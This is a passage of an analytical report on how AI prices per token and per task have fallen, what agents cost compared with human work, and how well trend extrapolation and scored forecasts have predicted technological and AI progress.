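| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at an equal score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at equal capability, average of models on sale | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |

The choice of estimate makes a large difference over three years, since a price that falls 5-fold a year drops to 1/125 of its starting level and one that falls 50-fold a year drops to 1/125,000. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower than Cottier's because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, start a year later and include far more models.

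Zhu's rate is lower still, probably because it averages over every model on sale, including those that buyers looking for low prices would avoid. But even for the cheapest models above January 2025's median capability, the price per token fell by only 37% a year. That level of capability was no longer new, and the rate is close to the 41% (1.7-fold) yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores. Prices in their highest band fell 31-fold a year.

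The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman seem the most useful for planning, because a buyer pays for all the tokens a model uses. Epoch AI also gives a 5- to 10-fold fall per year as a rough rule. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

These savings go to buyers who keep switching to the cheapest adequate model. A buyer who stays with one model saves 7% a year, by Zhu's figure. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* concludes that customers have little reason to commit to a vendor when a better, cheaper option may be weeks or months away. When developers train for the benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score also falls faster than the price of useful work.

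### Why prices fall

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its providers cannot charge much more than the computing costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat its price as a rough measure of technical cost. They divide out an estimate that hardware costs fall 30% a year and attribute the rest of the open-weight decline to algorithms. Any further decline across all models they put down to competition. Their figures imply this split, in yearly factors that multiply to the total:

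| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers every technical gain outside hardware, such as training small models on the answers of large ones and building mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The competition row is the least certain because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely.

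Cheaper hardware and better algorithms can lower prices year after year, but competition can eliminate a profit margin only once. If a provider charges three times its costs, rivals can force the price down threefold but no further. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that new capabilities lose value so quickly because the first company to offer one charges a premium until others catch up. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks.

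Prices may have fallen too far. In *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*, Lazarevič relates a warning by the Czech commentator Michal Bláha that AI companies are competing for customers at prices they may be unable to sustain, and will raise them when investors want their money back. Lazarevič expects the opposite because of the recent declines. List prices can't show who is right because they don't show what the service costs to provide.

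### Price per task

An agent's bill depends on which kinds of token it uses. At each step the agent sends the model its work so far, and the provider charges a reduced rate for this repeated text, called cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the usage of agents on programming tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. These are the shares when the model does little reasoning:

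| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |

An output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached input token, so a buyer can't estimate the bill well from the total number of tokens alone.

Changes in the price per token can also understate the saving on a task. Lazarevič gives the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as $5 per million fresh input tokens, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input, which are in the same ratio as Kimi K3's. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less for fresh input and output and 60% less for cached input. With the token shares in the table, the same number of tokens would cost 31% less. Anthropic puts the saving on a typical task at about 40%, because the new model also uses fewer tokens. It would have to use about 13% fewer to account for the difference.

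Token use can fall steeply on a fixed task. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 cost roughly three times as much per token, so the total cost fell about threefold even though token use fell almost ninefold.

But people rarely keep giving AI the same tasks. They move on to harder problems, let models reason for longer and run more agents, and each of these uses more tokens. Zhu tried to measure the net effect by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The first version of the paper concluded that the price per task had stopped falling. Zhu has since withdrawn that result, because the direction depends on the time window:

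| Period | Change in price per task, annualised |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | up 36% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | up 120% |
| March to July 2026 | down 38% |

The rows also differ in how the regression pools the months, and every interval includes zero. More seriously, the token counts come from a single round of measurements in July and August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the series can't show a model becoming more or less wordy over time. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices, so it can't be used to check their estimate.

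### Frontier cost

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching any earlier score fell. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

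The growth rate is uncertain because very few models set records. The paper's samples contain seven record-setters for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

Higher spending also accounts for some of the measured progress. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of the run held constant. A buyer with a fixed budget per question therefore saw about half as much progress as the headline scores suggest. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and programming benchmarks.

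Training the best models has also become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the training cost of frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, the cost rises about 43-fold in three years. Korinek and McKelvey put industry-wide spending on AI computing capacity at $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. Spending therefore grew about sixfold in two years, while a given capability became hundreds of times cheaper.

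### What agents cost per hour of human work

METR's time horizons show what agents can do when money is hardly a constraint, which METR (2026) describes as reporting the score at a high level of expenditure. Studies of falling prices instead fix a score and look for the lowest expenditure that reaches it. If agents need ever more computation to complete the longest tasks, the time horizons METR reports could grow faster than the ones buyers can afford.

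In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord tried to find out whether this is happening. He divided the cost of completing a task at the limit of an agent's time horizon by the hours the task takes a person. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR often keeps an agent running long after its performance has stopped improving, so Ord used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the cost per task, on logarithmic axes.

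On that chart, each diagonal line represents a constant hourly cost. For each agent, Ord found the diagonal that just touches its curve. The point where they touch is the "sweet spot", where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less additional task length. He also marked a saturation point, where lengthening the time horizon by 1% requires 10% more spending.

At their sweet spots, agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their abilities, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At that limit, the agent also fails half the time, and the buyer pays for the failures.

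Agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would make practical applications lag further and further behind METR's trend. The lag can be estimated from how fast the price of a fixed capability falls. If an agent first manages a task at ten times what a buyer would pay, and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the buyer waits 12 to 17 months.

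Ord's data have several weaknesses, most of which he points out himself. The chart covers few models, he did not plot costs against release dates, and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so the figures for those models may be several times too high. A contrary analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. On this account, bills grow because the tasks are longer. If a human costs $120 an hour, a model at 3% of that cost would complete a one-hour task for $3.60 and a 12-hour task for $43.

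Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models' running costs rose while the benchmark questions stayed the same, so longer tasks cannot fully explain the increase. But those costs could multiply many times and still be small next to an engineer's wage. Redwood's estimate gives reason to doubt that cost will soon limit agents on software tasks, though the 3% average may include individual tasks on which an agent runs up high costs and then fails.

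### METR's expenditure horizon

Agents also become worse value as the budget for a single problem grows. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget includes wages, tokens and computing for experiments. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program.

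METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two prolific contributors told METR that a further 1% speed-up takes around 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. An AI model that estimated the effort behind past contributions gave a similar figure, but METR considers both estimates very uncertain.

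METR then had agents start from a record set in March 2026, with budgets of around $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR put the highest expenditure horizon at about $3,000, while The Decoder put it at about $3,300.

At $2,500 per 1%, people would need $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement, well below the budget for its run. Stopping the agent early and running it again may not make it more cost-effective, because METR suspects that each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, a second run would add little.

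This also limits the benefit of falling prices. If Opus 4.8 became ten times cheaper, it would reach its 1.5% for a tenth of the money, but the expenditure horizon could not rise above $3,750, because above that amount people achieve more than the agent's maximum. METR likewise expects a more efficient set-up to save money without raising the maximum speed-up much. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would save even less.

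An expenditure horizon of $3,300 is about 1% of the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the speedrun. METR tested only agents working alone, and people who use agents as tools may do better than either agents or people working alone. The tests also left out Claude Opus 5 and other models available when The Decoder reported the results. If agents ever beat people at every budget, the curves for agents and people will no longer cross, and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

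### A worked budget

Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for an agent that uses a million tokens per task, and runs 1,000 tasks a month. Its spending is

price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Over the next year the price per token falls tenfold. The company gives the agent harder work, so tokens per task rise fivefold. Each task still costs less than before, so the company runs four times as many.

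| | This year | Next year | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 1/10 |
| Tokens per task | 1 million | 5 million | 5 |
| Price per task | $10 | $5 | 1/2 |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Monthly spending | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 |

A buyer who assumes a flat price per task budgets $40,000 for the 4,000 tasks, twice what they will cost. More likely, the buyer never plans for 4,000 tasks, because any task worth less than $10 looks unprofitable. If the buyer foresees the harder tasks but assumes a flat price per token, the budget rises to $200,000 and the buyer may never expand.

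A buyer who has read that token prices fall tenfold a year and expects their bill to fall at the same rate sets aside $1,000, which runs out on the second day of the month.

The tenfold price cut also depends on changing models. If the company keeps its old model and the price per token falls by Zhu's 7%, the same work costs about $186,000 a month.

Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly usage responds to price. When the price per task halves, spending stays level if usage doubles and grows if usage more than doubles. If price and usage keep changing at the same rates, the bill can compound even though each task gets cheaper. A bill that starts at $10,000 a month and doubles every year reaches $80,000 a month after three years, while a linear planner who saw it rise by $10,000 in the first year expects $40,000.

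Forecasting the three factors separately makes these errors easier to catch. Price trends are public, and the company can plan how many tasks it will run. Tokens per task are the hardest to look up because they depend on the work and on how long the model reasons. The company has to take them from its own usage records and update them whenever it changes models.

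## Hindcasts from other technologies

METR's time-horizon series goes back seven years and most AI price series go back three or four, so nobody can yet check how a ten-year forecast from them would have turned out. Solar panels, memory chips and industrial chemicals have much longer records. Researchers use these records for hindcasts, in which they make a forecast using only the data that existed at a past date and compare it with what followed.

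### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant factor per year:

c(t) = c₀ × e^(μt)

Here c₀ is today's cost and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

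Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane production in 1936, linked cost to output instead of time. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production x (every unit made so far) doubles:

c = B × x^(−w)

B is a constant, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), puts w at 0.38 for solar modules, which means the cost falls 23% per doubling. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds 0.34 for the cost of launching a kilogram into space, or 21% per doubling, though this is a fit to past data, not a hindcast.

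The laws suggest different policies. If making more units causes the cost to fall, a government can speed up the decline by buying more. Under Moore's law it can only wait. But the two are hard to tell apart when production itself grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(rt), then t equals ln x divided by r, up to a constant. Putting that into Moore's law gives

c ∝ x^(μ/r)

which is Wright's law with w = −μ/r. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the data agree closely. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured a μ of −0.121 and an r of 0.318. The ratio gives a w of 0.38, the same as their direct estimate.

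The laws could be told apart only if production grew unevenly. Yearly output does fluctuate, but one bad year barely changes cumulative production, so it follows a smooth exponential in most of the records.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their deployment has to slow before then. With plausible slower deployment, Wright's law gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and say it is still an open question which method is best.

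AI forecasters have the same difficulty with compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the time horizon grows as a power of effective training compute, resembles Wright's law, while METR's trend line resembles Moore's. Both fit the past because compute grew exponentially, and their forecasts differ only when compute growth changes.

### Six laws on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these laws with four others, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. For each possible date, they fitted every law to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

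| Law | What determines cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, weaker at long lead times |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short lead times |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long lead times |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for large, erratic errors |

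The laws that combine two causes forecast worse, although they sound more realistic. Nordhaus's law fitted the past well but predicted later values poorly, which is typical of a model with too many parameters for its data.

Nagy and colleagues also found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Knowing how erratic a particular technology is therefore helps a forecaster more than picking the right law.

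### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

To estimate how far a forecast is likely to miss, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Writing y for that logarithm,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the cost changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. In this random walk, a shock permanently shifts later costs, whereas a straight-line fit treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the trend. The random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead.

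The data came from 66 technologies. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their rates of improvement differ enormously:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | K as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 36% | 0.38 | 1.5 |
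| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Milk | 2% | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. If K is the volatility of a technology's progress, the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall in log cost accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that fast progress may amplify fluctuations or that investors trade risk against return.

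For each hindcast, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive yearly costs, which contain five changes, and forecast the cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward by a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. Long records yield far more forecasts than short ones, so milk alone, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth. They checked that giving each technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively.

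The forecast errors grew with lead time much as the random walk predicts. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window examined in detail. If growth rates had been shifting constantly, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at long lead times, but this bias was not statistically significant at lead times up to 11 years.

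### The error formula

Let τ be the lead time in years and m the number of yearly changes in the record. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of the forecast, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from future shocks. Each year adds one more shock. Because independent shocks partly cancel, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of years, and the typical error grows with the square root of that number. Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly could not avoid this error.

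The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift, which the forecaster estimates by averaging m noisy changes. That average has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster adds the same mistaken drift every year, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Future shocks cause most of the forecast error until the lead time exceeds the length of the record, after which the uncertain drift causes most of it.

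The factor in front accounts for estimating K from the same few changes. It is 2 when m is 5 and falls to 1.15 when m is 16.

In the hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond explain the excess by autocorrelation, meaning that one year's shock partly carries over into the next:

nₜ = vₜ + θ × vₜ₋₁

The v's are independent, and θ is the share that carries over. Bad years then tend to follow bad years, so the shocks cancel less. The bracket in the formula becomes

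[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With long records and lead times, this multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 matched the hindcasts, which gives a multiplier of 1.9.

But when Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the technologies themselves, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for something else the random walk leaves out. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, only that its error ranges are about right.

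Lafond and colleagues derived the matching formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 of these technologies. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's law, and their forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The comparison favours Wright's law a little, because its forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

### From one year to three

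Suppose a price has halved every year on average, from $3,200 five years ago to $100 today, and its yearly changes have a K of 0.3, close to that of hard disk drives. The record holds six yearly prices, so m is 5. The best forecast is $50 next year and $12.50 in three years.

With so few data, the forecast errors follow a Student distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. For five changes, 90% of outcomes fall within 2.13 × K × √(τ + τ²/m) of the forecast on the logarithmic scale.

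| Lead time | Best forecast | 90% range, independent shocks | 90% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $50 | $25–$101 | $25–$100 |
| 2 years | $25 | $9–$73 | $7–$89 |
| 3 years | $12.50 | $3–$51 | $2–$71 |

With independent shocks, τ + τ²/m rises from 1.2 after one year to 4.8 after three, so the forecast range doubles in width on the logarithmic scale. The price could differ from the forecast by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of four after three years. Autocorrelation raises the three-year factor to 5.7, though Farmer and Lafond warn that the corrected formula is only approximate for such a short record.

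A flat price of $100 is at the edge of the range after one year and well outside it after three. Six observations are therefore enough to reject a flat price, but not enough to tell the buyer whether to set aside $2 or $70.

Using 17 yearly prices instead of six narrows the three-year range to about $4–$44, but more history can narrow it only so far. Even if the forecaster knew both the drift and K exactly, future shocks would leave a range of about $4–$37.

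Farmer and Lafond made a real forecast for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They forecast that the price would keep falling at its historical rate of about 10% a year. Their parameters imply a price of about 30 cents in 2023, with a 95% range from 7 cents to about $1.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 price at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, slightly below the central forecast even before adjusting for inflation. The price was likely to fall within such a wide range, so the accuracy of the central forecast is more impressive, but this is a single case.

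### Trends that slowed or reversed

Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in technology, has slowed. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first, then every 18 months, and later every two years.

A slowdown like this can make a linear plan look accurate. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year and, from the date of the forecast, doubles only every two years. After three years it stands at 2.8 times its starting level. A linear plan that repeats last year's gain each year gives 2.5, and a compounding forecast of continued yearly doubling gives 8. After ten years the quantity stands at 32 times its starting level. The linear plan gives 6, which is about five times too low, and the compounding forecast gives 1,024, which is 32 times too high. A forecaster who re-estimates the growth rate every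 year would avoid most of the compounding forecast's error.

Other trends have reversed. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for decades until about 1980 and then began to rise, according to research that Farmer and Lafond cite. Coal makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity and its price has no long-term trend, so even free power plants could not cut the total by more than about 60%.

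The cost of wind power has a similar floor. Baumgärtner and Farmer split its investment cost into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs have not fallen in nearly three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. Extrapolating each part separately gives a wind electricity cost of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with a floor of about $35. Extrapolating the total would miss the floor, because the falling part dominates early on.

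The price of an AI task could behave the same way. If a $10 task consists of $9 for tokens and $1 for a person to check the result, and tokens get ten times cheaper each year, the total falls to $1.90 after one year and $1.09 after two. The fivefold drop in the first year is a poor guide to the second, when the price falls by less than half.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example of progress that followed an S-curve, and acknowledges that no process can grow forever. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) developed a method for forecasting technologies that spread along S-curves, with error ranges checked against past cases. The method's 90% range for world solar electricity production in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread despite decades of data on solar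 production.

### Applying the results to AI

AI records are too short for the error formula. The data behind METR's 131-day doubling time start with GPT-4 in March 2023, which leaves only three full yearly changes. With m = 3, the denominator of the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) is zero, so the expected squared error is infinite. A forecaster can still give a range, but its tails are so fat that the formula is little help in judging how large a miss could be.

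Measuring more often solves only part of this problem. In a random walk, the estimated drift is the difference between the last and first values divided by the time between them, and the values in between cancel out. Quarterly data would improve the estimate of K but leave the drift as uncertain as before. Testing more AI systems reduces measurement error, which is temporary and large in METR's case, but it can't show whether the past three years were unusually good for AI research.

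AI trends are also faster than anything in the hindcasts. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, got about 2.3 times cheaper each year, whereas the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, most of which improved by less than 10% a year. If the link between speed and volatility still held at AI's pace, a fivefold yearly fall would imply a K of about 1.2, so an ordinary year could differ from the trend by a factor of 3.5.

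Farmer and Lafond gained confidence in their error ranges by pooling many technologies with largely separate histories. AI has dozens of benchmarks, but they test the same few model families, so their forecast errors are correlated. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that their solar installation costs from 42 countries contain only about five independent series, because all the countries follow the same global trend. Time horizons, capability indices and benchmark prices may similarly provide little more than one independent case.

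The choice of technologies makes the hindcasts look better than a forecaster should expect. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Solar modules have since become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond excluded nuclear power and 12 other technologies for not improving. They judged improvement over each technology's whole record, which someone forecasting halfway through would not have had. Lafond and colleagues also acknowledge a strong bias in the underlying database, because its compilers took the series from published studies of falling costs. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence of how reliably progress continues in technologies that kept improving than of how often a promising trend fails.

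Changing units are a problem in forecasting both AI and other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, each television set counts as one unit, even though the sets' quality rose over time. Farmer and Lafond expect better units to improve the forecasts. AI measures change faster. Under Costa's conversion between METR's two task suites, a 512-fold increase on the old suite would be a 1,900-fold increase on the new one.

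The largest gap in this evidence is that nearly all the hindcasts concern the cost of existing products rather than ability. Only two of Lafond and colleagues' 51 technologies, milk and cars, are measured by performance instead. Someone forecasting the price of memory chips can assume that factories will keep making them, but someone forecasting a one-month time horizon has to assume that developers will build a system unlike any that exists. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, plans to extend this research to how fast AI improves and spreads.

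Until such results exist, the price of a fixed capability is the AI measure most like the data in the hindcasts. A constant drift is doubtful even for this measure, because the price falls more slowly as the capability ages. A buyer can allow for that by estimating the drift from capabilities of a similar age.

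## Scored forecasts of AI progress

People publish dated forecasts about AI before the outcome is known, whereas hindcasts test a formula on existing data. These forecasts also combine trend lines with judgement about what companies will do. Enough of them can now be scored to show where forecasters tend to be wrong. Most forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low, while some forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too high and others too low.

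### What a fair test requires

A fair test starts with a number, a date and a measure that the forecaster fixed in advance. The forecaster also has to give a range, because a single number nearly always misses by something. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Anyone can achieve that with absurdly wide ranges, so scoring rules penalise width as well as misses. One standard rule for a 90% range from l to u is

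score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from the range to the outcome)

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster expects a time horizon of 5 to 9 hours and another expects 2 to 20. Measured in doublings, the ranges are 0.85 and 3.3 wide. If the outcome is 7 hours, those widths are the scores and the narrow range wins. If it is 12 hours, the narrow range scores 9.1 and loses badly. The rule treats a miss on the high side exactly like a miss on the low side, which informal scorekeeping often fails to do.

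A forecast's score means little without a naive baseline to compare it with, such as "no change" or "the past growth rate continues". A forecaster who can't do better than extending the past trend has added nothing to it. The measure also has to stay the same between forecast and outcome, and AI benchmarks often change.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The first results came ten months later.

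| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Four independent, well-calibrated ranges would produce two or more misses about 5% of the time. But one better language model can raise both scores, so these two misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two unrelated ones would be. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast.

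The best score on MATH was 6.9% in 2021 and had risen to about 50% when the forecasting question closed. The forecasters' prediction was 38 points too low, and a forecast of no change would have been 43 points too low. In log-odds, the actual gain was about four times what the forecasters expected. Nearly all of the gain came from one model, Minerva, which its developers published on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7% and the same forecast would have been too high.

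Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The score on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the score on MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Steinhardt had written that he could easily imagine specific improvements adding 14 points on MATH, and by his count the score rose by 18. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he forgot that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

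The MATH result depended on which methods the rules allowed. The paper that reached 69.6% also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but Steinhardt disqualified it because it used training data that the rules excluded. Soon after the closing date, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, and his readers argued over whether that score should count, since the problems were written for people without calculators.

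The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and 89 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. Their benchmark forecasts were for 2024, so Steinhardt, writing in 2023, did not have the results and could only compare the forecasts with those on Metaculus, whose forecasters had an extra year of data. The table gives the probability, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 result on each benchmark would exceed each group's 95th percentile.

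| Group | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

If Metaculus was right, a well-calibrated group would have 5% in both columns. The ranking is provisional because it is based on a comparison between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, those questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy, so the experts could still have been more accurate on AI.

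Respondents to a separate survey about the end of 2025 did much better. The first three rows below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the last comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
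| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |

The median forecast for OSWorld missed by 13 points. The previous best score was 24.5%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 48. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3%, and correcting it doubled the median forecast's error.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who joined in August 2025, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. Most of the panel therefore expected less for the end of 2026 than the survey's median respondent had expected for the end of 2025, so forecasts may depend more on who answers than on how recent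 their information is. The best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI systems reached 53% a year early.

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look tiny, although it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale.

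The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon fit the first explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel typically forecast about 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. By May METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes, somewhat less than the four hours Naam reads off its chart. If the horizon was one hour in February, the figure Naam gives for Claude Opus 4.6, the old doubling time of seven months implies 2.9 hours by the end of December, and the newer one of 131 days implies 5.7 hours. The panel's forecast is close to the old trend, while Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, is close to the newer one.

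The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take years. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

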